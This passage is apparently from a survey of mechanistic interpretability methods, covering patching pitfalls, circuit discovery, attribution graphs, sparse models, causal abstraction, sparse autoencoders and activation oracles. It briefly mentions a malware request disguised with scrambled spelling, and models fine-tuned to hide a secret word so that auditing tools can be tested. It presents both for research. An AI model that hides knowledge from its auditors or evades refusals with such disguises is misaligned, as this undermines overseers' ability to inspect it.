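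Patching part of an activation carries a further risk. If a concept is a direction, it makes sense to swap only that direction and leave everything else alone. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the direction, adjusting it until the patch changes the output as intended. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that the search can succeed by activating a path the model doesn't normally use. Patching along a direction $v$ of length 1, from prompt A into prompt B, gives

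$$x_B' = x_B + (v \cdot x_A - v \cdot x_B)\,v.$$

Suppose the activation has two numbers. The first differs between the prompts, but no later layer uses it. Changing the second would change the answer, but it is zero on both prompts. So $x_A = (1, 0)$ and $x_B = (-1, 0)$, and patching either number alone leaves the output unchanged. Now patch along the diagonal direction $v = (0.71,\ 0.71)$ instead. The dot products of $x_A$ and $x_B$ with $v$ are 0.71 and −0.71, so patching from A into B gives $(0, 1)$. This changes the second number and therefore the answer, so the patch seems to have located the concept in an activation that the model wasn't using to choose its answer.

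Makelov and colleagues found a case of this in GPT-2 small. On the Mary-and-John task, DAS found a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to encode the positions of the names, although that layer contributes almost nothing to the behaviour. The hidden activations of MLPs are especially prone to this problem because the matrix that maps them back to the residual stream sends many directions to zero. The researchers also found a direction for the same information in the residual stream, and that one held up in further tests.

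The same algebra is also consistent with the MLP layer really carrying the concept, along two directions whose effects normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues find this implausible because nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components would have to contain such a pair. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) report in *Whose Effect Is It?* that Wu and colleagues dispute the dormant-path interpretation.

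Tanyel and Ayvaz propose also patching the whole activation, a check that works on either reading. In the toy example this gives $(1, 0)$, and the answer does not change. Patching along the direction perpendicular to $v$ gives $(0, -1)$, which moves the answer as far in the wrong direction as patching along $v$ moves it in the right one. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect.

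Intervening on a learned direction often changes a model's answer more than replacing the entire prompt does. On a film-review task in the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, a DAS direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far. The usual DAS objective keeps rewarding larger effects, and most of these excesses disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained DAS to match the effect of the full replacement. A larger effect is therefore not evidence that a researcher has isolated a concept more cleanly.

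### Automated search and its scores

Wang and colleagues found their 26 heads largely by hand. A simple automated search works backwards from the output. It patches one connection at a time with its value from a changed prompt, and deletes the connection for good if the output moves by less than a set threshold. This takes at least one run of the model per connection. Attribution patching is a faster approximation that estimates all the effects at once from the slope of the output:

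$$\text{effect} \approx (x_{\text{changed}} - x_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \frac{\partial z}{\partial x}.$$

The estimate is poor where the output responds nonlinearly. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) identifies slow searches and approximation errors as the common weaknesses of existing methods, and computes each component's contribution from a set of equations. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, treat the search as an optimisation problem. Haklay and colleagues criticise existing methods for assuming that a circuit is the same at every token position.

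Most searches use some version of the three scores that Wang and colleagues introduced. Let $M$ be the full model, $C$ the circuit, and $F$ the average logit difference when only the named components work normally. A faithful circuit has a small $|F(M) - F(C)|$. For a complete circuit,

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

must be small for every subset $K$ of the circuit. In other words, disabling the same parts should hurt the circuit and the model equally. Minimality requires that each component $v$ make a large difference in at least one setting, so for some subset $K$ of the other components,

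$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

must be large. This is why Wang and colleagues can count two parallel circuits together as minimal.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so researchers test only some of them, and a completeness score covers only the subsets tested. All three scores also depend on whether researchers disable a component by replacing its activation with zeros, with its average, or with its activation on another prompt. More than one circuit can score well on the same task.

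### Attribution graphs

In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for tracing a single output through features. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, first train a cross-layer transcoder, a replacement network for all of a model's MLPs. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one:

$$\hat{y}^{\,\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'},$$

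where $a^{\ell'}$ holds the feature strengths at layer $\ell'$ and $\hat{y}^{\,\ell}$ is the predicted MLP output at layer $\ell$. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, the largest transcoder has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active per token. Its normalised reconstruction error is 21.7%. In a smaller research model with 18 layers, swapping in the best transcoder preserved the most likely next token on only half of the test prompts, which excluded easy predictions.

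Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a separate replacement model for each prompt. They fix the attention patterns and rescaling steps at their values from the original run, and add error nodes to make up the difference between the transcoder's output and the output it was meant to reproduce. These nodes guarantee that the replacement model's final output matches the original's exactly, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

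With these parts frozen, features affect each other linearly. The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has strength

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

the activation of $s$ times a fixed weight, and the edges into a feature add up to its input. Even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so an algorithm keeps only the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output, direct or indirect. For one prompt, the default setting left 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70. Keeping 236 nodes raised this to 0.87, and keeping 27 lowered it to 0.58. Completeness here has a different meaning from Wang and colleagues' score: it is roughly the share of the input to important nodes that comes from features in the graph and not from error nodes or pruned ones. Researchers then group related features by hand.

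*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) used the method to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might have memorised the link between the two cities, or it might first work out that the state is Texas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital. The Texas features and the capital-naming features then activate features that promote "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut that bypasses Texas.

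The researchers then intervened in the original model by pushing the Dallas features to a negative multiple of their normal strength. The Texas features weakened, the capital-naming features barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the capital-naming features, the model gave answers that were not capitals. They also traced the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, then replaced the Texas features in the Dallas prompt with the California features from the Oakland prompt. The model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the intermediate step, since a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not explain why changing the state changes the capital.

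However, Grant and colleagues note that interventions of this kind multiply feature values by up to 15, which may well take the model outside its normal range. The patching technique also holds earlier layers at preset values, so effects on features in those layers automatically match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put most weight on changes in the model's output.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a toy model with a known mechanism, in which the transcoder rewrote a computation of several steps as a sum of one-step computations. The usual sparsity penalties can favour this. In the Dallas case, such a bias would tend to hide the Texas step rather than create a false one, so the two-step finding looks fairly safe, but the shortcut is more doubtful.

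Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs give them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try. The published cases come from that quarter, and even those capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Tests over many features had mixed results. In the 18-layer model, a graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. The replacement model also predicted the direction of a disturbance well after one layer (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but its errors grew considerably over further layers.

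Many failures come from the frozen attention patterns. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but can't explain why an induction head attended to that word. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed the model copying the letter of the right option but not how it identified that option. In other cases the error nodes hide the mechanism. When someone disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace the model's refusal to its cause.

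Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for open-weight models. Arora and colleagues built a circuit-tracing pipeline that uses the model's own neurons instead of a transcoder.

### Training models to have small circuits

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) changed the model instead of the method used to explain it. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron connects to only a few others.

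They trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest set of nodes that reached a target loss while all other nodes stayed at their average activation. A node is very small, such as a single neuron or one number that an attention head reads. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicts code equally well. Deleting only the circuit badly damaged performance on the task.

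One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 edges, closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early MLP has one neuron that detects an opening quote of either kind, and another that is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening quote and copies the value of the second to the end of the string, where that value determines the closing mark. This explanation covers why the head attends where it does, which attribution graphs leave out. Gao and colleagues note that Kamath and colleagues have since extended attribution graphs to attention, but that the results are not usually simple.

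Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. At a fixed total size, setting more weights to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both, but Gao and colleagues have not scaled beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. They don't expect such models ever to reach the frontier.

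They suggest using sparse models to study ordinary ones by training the two together with "bridges" that translate activations between them. In a preliminary test, they changed the quote-type signal in a sparse model and translated the change into its ordinary partner, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. Another test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which is not true of an ordinary model.

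The February 2026 replication *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits on two language tasks, with a weaker result on a third. But it found that the search can also produce circuits for things the model does not do. The author invented a nonsense task in which the right next word is "is" after a clause about a man and "when" after a clause about a woman. A circuit of about 30 nodes was enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the sensible version with "he" and "she". A commenter on the post suggests that someone who can delete any nodes in a large network can pick deletions whose side effects combine to give almost any answer.

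The replication disabled nodes by setting them to zero, which gave smaller circuits than replacing them with averages, as Gao and colleagues did. The author concedes that using averages might have given more faithful circuits, so the result casts doubt on the search method more than on the quote circuit. The commenter suggests deleting random or adversarially chosen subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, so that the search can't rely on one convenient combination. Gao and colleagues also say that full confidence in their circuits would need a stricter test than theirs.

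### How far a circuit result reaches

A circuit result shows that certain components reproduce the model's output, to within the measured error, on the prompts the researchers tested and with the rest of the model disabled in a particular way. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching supports no conclusion about prompts of other kinds. A circuit can still suggest what the model will do on those prompts, but the prediction has to be tested.

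Gao and colleagues made such a prediction from a circuit that determines whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. The circuit estimates nesting depth by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. If that is right, a very long nested list should dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, and stray opening brackets in an earlier comment should make it close too many. Both kinds of input caused the predicted errors in the full model, and long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability.

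In the replication, many circuits failed to predict the model's behaviour on new prompts. The prompts have the form "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", and the right continuation is the pronoun for the first person, here "him". In all the prompts used to find the circuit, the two people were of opposite gender, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that does not fit the second person. On new prompts with two people of the same gender, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81, so it must have been tracking the first name. Of 100 searches from different random starting points, 77 found a circuit that met the target on the original prompts, but many of those circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on the new ones.

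## Whether the evidence singles out one explanation

All 77 circuits in the pronoun replication met the same target, but many failed on new prompts, so meeting the target didn't settle which circuit, if any, described the model. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if only one value of it fits the available observations. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) extends the term to an explanation that is the only one to meet a fixed standard of validity.

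### Thousands of explanations for one tiny network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute XOR, using two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. The network is small enough for a computer to list every possible circuit in it. They ran each circuit with the rest of the network deleted, and 85 circuits still gave the right answer every time.

Méloux and colleagues then asked which logic gate each neuron in a circuit computes. A gate outputs 0 or 1 but a neuron's activation can be any number, so they needed a cut-off above which an activation counts as 1. Suppose a neuron adds two inputs that are each 0 or 1. It computes OR with a cut-off of 0.5 and AND with a cut-off of 1.5. They kept every interpretation of a neuron that was consistent with the interpretations of the neurons feeding into it. The 85 circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations in total,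 an average of about 536 per circuit.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that might carry it out. One way to compute XOR is "at least one input, but not both", and another is "the first without the second, or the second without the first". There are 56 such formulas up to the depth they allowed. They tested only two of them, and both fit the network perfectly, in 159 different ways altogether.

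These counts overstate the disagreement somewhat, since the 85 circuits include the whole network and others with redundant parts. But preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate. Among other networks trained on various gates, none had exactly one circuit interpretation, and the median number rose from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five.

Large language models might have fewer competing explanations, because each neuron has to serve more tasks. Training the small networks on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though the effect levelled off after four gates. Nobody can list every circuit in a large model. Méloux and colleagues searched only the last few layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, which was bigger than the logic-gate networks, and found 3,209 valid circuits.

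### Matching an algorithm to a network

Causal abstraction is the most developed definition of what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) sets out a version that starts by dividing the network's activations into blocks, one block $h_V$ for each variable $V$ of the algorithm. Some activations may be left over. A function $\tau_V$ translates the values of $h_V$ into values of $V$, and every value of $V$ must be reachable. Together these functions form a map $\tau$ from states of the network to states of the algorithm.

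The algorithm $A$ is a constructive causal abstraction of the network $N$ if, for every input $x$ and every value $c$ of a block,

$$\tau\big(N(x;\ h_V \leftarrow c)\big) = A\big(x;\ V \leftarrow \tau_V(c)\big).$$

The left side runs the network with the block held at $c$ and translates the resulting state. The right side runs the algorithm with $V$ held at the translated value. The two sides must also agree when several blocks are held at once, and when none are.

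The variables may not line up with separate neurons, so researchers often recode a layer's activations with an invertible function $\phi$, called an alignment map, before assigning the blocks. DAS, the search method that Makelov and colleagues tested, learns this map by training. In standard DAS, $\phi$ is a rotation, so each variable corresponds to a set of directions.

Nobody can test every value of a block, so researchers use values that occur on real inputs. An interchange intervention runs the network on a base input $x$ and a source input $x'$, and recodes the activations of one layer as $z = \phi(h(x))$ and $z' = \phi(h(x'))$. It then moves the block for $V$ from the source to the base and undoes the recoding:

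$$h^* = \phi^{-1}(z'_V,\ z_{\text{rest}}).$$

The network finishes its run from $h^*$, and its output counts as correct if it equals $A(x;\ V \leftarrow V(x'))$, the algorithm's output on the base input with $V$ set to its value on the source input. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of correct outputs over many pairs of inputs. The procedure is a form of patching in which the algorithm determines the expected output in advance.

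For the Mary-and-John task, one candidate algorithm has a single variable that records whether the giver was named first or second, and it outputs the name in the other position. Suppose the base is "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and the source is a sentence about Alice and Bob in which Alice is named first and is the giver. Copying the variable's value from the source to the base should make the model answer "John" rather than "Alice" or "Bob", because the variable records only the giver's position.

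### When every algorithm fits

The definition puts no limit on how complicated $\phi$ can be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without a limit, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves the task, as far as interchange interventions can show. The theorem has four further premises:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
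- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

The second premise almost always holds for transformers before training, if we ignore rounding. The third premise can fail in theory, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models can produce all their outputs in practice.

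Roughly, the proof works because $\phi$ can act as a lookup table. No two inputs share an activation, so $\phi$ can map each activation to the values the algorithm's variables would take on that input, placing them in the right blocks. After an interchange, $\phi^{-1}$ can map the new combination to an activation that yields the output the algorithm requires. Because the map itself can carry out the algorithm's computation, the match gives no information about the network.

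The theorem covers only networks that solve the task, but in experiments the matching also worked on networks that don't. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest sizes learn the Mary-and-John task. With a small neural network as the alignment map, the order algorithm reached 100% IIA even on models with random initial weights. With rotations, by contrast, IIA on the 410-million-parameter model rose during training roughly in step with the model's own accuracy, and came close to perfect only at the end.

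One possible response is therefore to allow only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats the choice of which maps to allow as part of deciding which operations on a network may count as evidence for an abstraction. As of August 2025, it reported no known causal variable that a pretrained large language model represents nonlinearly, so the restriction would not have excluded any known case. But researchers who search with linear maps will mostly find linear representations, which partly explains why no nonlinear ones were known.

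*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even some linear maps can link causally unrelated features so that they behave like the variable a researcher is looking for. In one task, a map made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. Maps limited to rotations are less prone to this, but they failed on tasks that needed a more flexible map.

Another safeguard is to test the map on inputs it wasn't trained on. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, IIA was low. This seems the most useful of the three restrictions, because it penalises lookup tables without assuming anything about how models store information. However, it doesn't guarantee a unique explanation, since two different maps could both generalise to the new names.

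### Different seeds, different features

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have a similar problem. Their training starts from random weights, which should hardly matter if they recovered a model's true features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on the sixth MLP of Pythia 160M. Each had 32,768 features and saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so they differed only in the random seed that set their starting weights.

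Paulo and Belrose paired the two SAEs' features one to one, making the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a feature as shared if it got the same partner whether matched by encoder or decoder direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. By this measure, 42% of features were shared. When they compared nine SAEs, about 35% of one SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight. In Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 features each shared only 30% of them.

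Some of the unmatched features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted quite well where it fired. A single SAE therefore misses features that a reader would find meaningful. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up a model's activations but does not give a complete list of the features the model uses.

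Defenders answer that the instability depends on how researchers train the SAE. Paulo and Belrose themselves found more overlap with longer training, smaller dictionaries and the older type of SAE that penalises total feature strength. *Position* (2025) argues that researchers should measure consistency routinely. It reports a score of 0.80 for SAEs that keep only the strongest features, given suitable design choices. This score averages the similarity of matched features, so it isn't directly comparable with the 42%.

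*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) offers a different defence. Features that do not individually reappear in another SAE may still span a subspace of activation space that the other SAE recovers. If so, claims about the subspace are safer than claims about any one feature in it.

Consistency would not prove that the features are right, since a method can make the same mistake every time. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested for correctness on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at once. They set each SAE to the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, four kinds of SAE all explained 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all of them among the most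 common, and the fourth recovered 43%.

### Features in untrained networks

A network that has learned nothing can also produce good scores. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. As a control, they fed a trained model random noise in place of each token's vector.

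They sampled 100 features from each SAE. A language model described each feature, then used the description to judge whether the tokens highlighted in a passage were the ones that activated the feature. The scores for trained and random models were similar, especially at the larger sizes, while the control stayed near chance.

The features themselves differed between the random and trained models. In a random model, one feature responded to the word "trainers" and another to "papers". Such features are easy to describe accurately because even random layers preserve much of the information about the input word. Only the trained models had features that responded to many words with a common theme, such as economic development, and these became more common in later layers. The result shows that a high average score is not evidence of learned computation, and Heap and colleagues recommend also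 measuring how abstract the features are. They do not claim that SAEs find nothing in trained models.

Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the SAE instead of the model. They fixed some of its weights at random values, or let its decoder directions move only slightly from a random start, and trained the rest on activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs, 0.69 compared with 0.72 for detecting concepts, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on a test of targeted edits.

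Even with the limit on movement, though, the directions had considerable room to learn. Each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, but could still reach a similarity of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that point, and in a space of 2,304 dimensions, random directions are almost perpendicular. The versions with fully fixed weights are a cleaner test because they don't leave this room.

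### Explanations as statistical estimates

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions shown, because the analysis made so many comparisons that some came out positive by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability needs the statistical discipline that neuroscience adopted after errors like this.

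The paper treats an explanation as a simplified model whose job is to answer questions about the network. Researchers should state which questions it must answer and how often each arises (a distribution $\mu$), which kinds of explanation they will consider (a set $\mathcal{E}$), and how they measure error ($D$). The error of an explanation $e$ is then

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D(q(N),\ S_e(q))\big],$$

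where $q(N)$ is the network's true answer to question $q$ and $S_e(q)$ is the answer that the explanation gives. The problem is identifiable if exactly one explanation in $\mathcal{E}$ has the lowest error. If several tie, researchers should report all of them. IIA fits this scheme, with interchange interventions as the questions, and so do circuit scores and probe accuracy.

Researchers should also test their results against explicit alternatives, such as the same network with random weights. They run the whole method on $B$ randomised networks and count how many, $k$, score at least as well as the real one. The p-value is

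$$\hat p = \frac{1+k}{B+1}.$$

If 3 of 100 random networks do as well as the real one, the p-value is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty random networks are enough to get a p-value below 0.05, provided none of them does as well.

The paper applied this test to probes for positive and negative film reviews in BERT, an early language model. Probes on every layer did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of the model. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers passed. A third test used probes that predict the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia 160M's activations. Earlier work had taken the success of such probes as a sign that language models have a map of the world. The token vectors alone, before any layer had processed them, explained about 45% of the variance. The last layers of the trained model did clearly better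 than random ones, so the model adds some information, but much of the apparent map was already in its input.

Outperforming a random network suggests that the method has detected something learned, but not that the proposed mechanism is right and another learned mechanism is wrong. Distinguishing the two mechanisms requires tests on which they would produce different results.

Suppose nodes $A$ and $B$ both copy an input $X$, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. Wang and colleagues imagined this case of two parallel circuits. If the nodes outside an explanation are set to zero, $A$ alone, $B$ alone and the pair all reproduce the output perfectly. Choosing the smallest circuit still leaves a tie between $A$ and $B$. But if $A$ is set to 1 when $X$ is 0, the network outputs 1, while an explanation that contains only $B$ predicts 0. The same test on $B$ rules out $A$ alone, so only the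 pair is left.

Adding questions can never increase the number of perfect explanations. In a large model, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish between rival explanations. Under the framework, researchers can also choose $\mu$ and $\mathcal{E}$ to favour the explanation they prefer, as long as they declare the choice so that readers can judge it.

### When several explanations are harmless

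One could accept that several explanations fit the evidence equally well. Méloux and colleagues note that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions, and that this causes physicists no problems. On this pragmatic view, an explanation only has to help people predict or control the model.

The view is right about explanations that agree on everything anyone will use them for, but explanations that agree on a test set may still differ in other uses. In the two-node example, if an engineer accepts the explanation that contains only $A$ and deletes $A$ to remove the behaviour, the behaviour will remain.

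A useful test would show which differences between explanations matter. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, call two interpretations equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. They estimate this for a pair of models without having to say what either interpretation is. Starting from each model, they create variants by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the interpretation unchanged. They then check whether a variant's activations are closer to those of another variant of the same model or to those of the other model, allowing for linear transformations. If $p$ is the share of comparisons in which its own family is closer, the score is

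$$1 - |2p - 1|.$$

It is 1 if neither is closer more often than the other, and 0 if a variant is always closer to its own family.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on transformers whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once, and built 100 transformers for each. Four algorithms sort the list and two look for duplicates. All 600 transformers were at least 96% accurate, so it was hard to distinguish them by their outputs. Models with the same algorithm scored high. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms, and 0.01 between the sorting algorithms and those that look for duplicates.

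In a comparison of GPT-2 and Pythia models on the Mary-and-John task, the average score was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier circuit studies, which found different mechanisms in GPT-2 and Pythia. The within-family scores also suggest that an explanation of Pythia 160M may apply to the 2.8-billion-parameter version, which would reduce the work needed to explain the larger model.

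The method doesn't fully avoid non-identifiability, because it relies on a circuit to determine which components can be altered, and that circuit may be one of many that fit the evidence. A score also can't determine how much difference between explanations is acceptable, because that depends on their purpose. The difference between two ways of sorting a list doesn't matter to someone who only wants to predict a model's answers, but it does matter to someone who plans to edit the sorting step.

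## Explaining activations in sentences

Features and circuits help a reader only once someone has described what each part represents. Language models have been writing these descriptions automatically since 2023, and newer methods skip the features and turn a whole activation into a few sentences of English. These sentences are easy to read and often sound right, but a plausible description can still be unfaithful to the activation.

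### Labels for neurons and features

The first large attempt came from OpenAI researchers, who labelled neurons in GPT-2 in 2023. As Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe the procedure, a model examines the texts on which a neuron is most active and notes what they have in common. To test the label, a second model sees only the label and some new text, and predicts how strongly the neuron will fire on each token. If $a_t$ is the real activation on token $t$ and $\hat a_t$ the predicted one, the label's score is their correlation:

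$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})^2}}.$$

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the neuron's activation, and 0 means they are unrelated to it.

The OpenAI researchers pointed out that this score can't distinguish what a neuron responds to from something that merely goes along with it. Suppose a neuron fires on Canadian cities, but its strongest examples all come from hockey reports about Toronto. The labels "Toronto", "Canadian cities" and "places with a hockey team" would all predict those examples well. However, "Toronto" is too narrow, and "places with a hockey team" is partly too broad and would fail on a travel guide.

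Later scoring methods take less compute and use more varied examples. In detection, a model reads the label and decides which of several passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, which Heap and colleagues used on random networks, the model judges highlighted tokens instead of whole passages. Researchers now also write labels from examples across the whole range of activation strengths, not just the strongest.

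EleutherAI, a research group, tested whether such labels are precise enough to replace the encoder of an SAE. It gave Llama 3.1 8B a short text and a feature's label and asked whether the feature was active on the last token. The model identified 42% of the active features with labels written from the whole range of examples, and 34% with labels written from only the strongest examples. Telling the model how well each label had scored in earlier tests raised the first figure to 58%.

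It also correctly ruled out about 90% of inactive features, but only about 50 of this SAE's 131,000 features are active at a time. An error rate of 10% means about 13,000 false alarms, so only about one in 600 of the features it picked out would be active. Even for features known to be active, its guesses about their strength correlated only weakly with the true values (0.1 to 0.2). The neuron descriptions that Tigges and colleagues obtained from AI agents did much better, but the researchers simulated neurons already chosen for study, which avoids false alarms.

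All these labels depend on which texts researchers happened to collect. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) avoids this by fine-tuning a language model to write a label when researchers insert the feature's direction into the model's own activations. The same method works for whole activations.

### Models that answer questions about activations

*LatentQA* introduced the task of answering open-ended questions about an activation. According to Barez and colleagues, a commercial language model writes the prompt, question and answer for each training example. The prompt sets up some attribute, for instance by telling the target model to talk like a pirate, and the question is about that attribute, such as "What is the assistant's tone?" Researchers give the target model the prompt and record its activations. A second model, the decoder, then learns to answer the question from those activations.

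Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained decoders on a wider range of tasks, in the hope that they would answer questions unlike any in their training. Their activation oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the target model. Its prompt contains a placeholder token for each activation, followed by a question. After the oracle's second layer, they add the activation $v$ to the placeholder's own vector $h$, scaled to the same length:

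$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}.$$

The oracle was trained on about a million examples of three kinds. Some were *LatentQA*'s questions about the assistant's instructions. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review is positive. In the rest, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the activations. In a comparison that held the total at 400,000 examples, adding this prediction task improved most results.

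The hardest tests used models fine-tuned to keep a secret. In one, a version of Gemma 2 9B gives hints about a secret word but never states it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. In another, researchers taught models facts about 100 fictional people, then gave the models only a person's name. Oracles for the open models answered questions about that person correctly about 14% of the time, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 did so 35% of the time. These rates are low, but the oracles couldn't have taken the answers from the prompt, which didn't contain them.

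On ordinary text, it is much harder to establish that an oracle's answers draw on anything in the activations beyond the input text. The oracle can recover the text from the activations and then answer as any reader of the text would, which researchers call text inversion. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that, on several standard tests, a model given only the text matched or beat the methods that read activations. According to *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, text inversion explains many of the apparent successes of the released oracles. Their answers were often too vague to be wrong, and when asked for specifics, they gave confident but made-up details. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports modest improvements from training on questions that text inversion cannot answer.

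Oracles' answers also come without a confidence estimate. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compared five ways of estimating confidence on the secret-word task. Having the oracle score each possible answer worked best, but the auditor must list those answers in advance, so this method is little help to an auditor who doesn't know what to look for. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that fine-tuned oracles can also have blind spots for particular concepts.

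Training an oracle requires questions with known answers. Researchers have those answers when the questions are about a text or an attribute they put into the prompt, but nobody has a set of correct answers about what a model was planning or suspecting. Oracles trained on the first kind of question have to generalise to the second, and nobody can directly check whether they do.

### Natural language autoencoders

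In May 2026, Anthropic published *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), which presents a method that needs no such answers. The method trains one model to describe an activation and another to rebuild the activation from the description. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has the same overall design as an SAE, but uses a passage of English instead of a list of features.

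The verbaliser, $V$, is a copy of the target model. Its prompt asks for a description of a vector, and the activation, multiplied by a constant, takes the place of one token in that prompt. The verbaliser then writes four or five short paragraphs. The reconstructor, $R$, is another copy of the target model, cut off after the layer that the activation came from. It reads the description, and a learned linear map (plus a constant) converts its activation on the last token into an estimate of the original. Training minimises

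$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(\cdot \mid h)}\big[\,\|h - R(z)\|^2\,\big],$$

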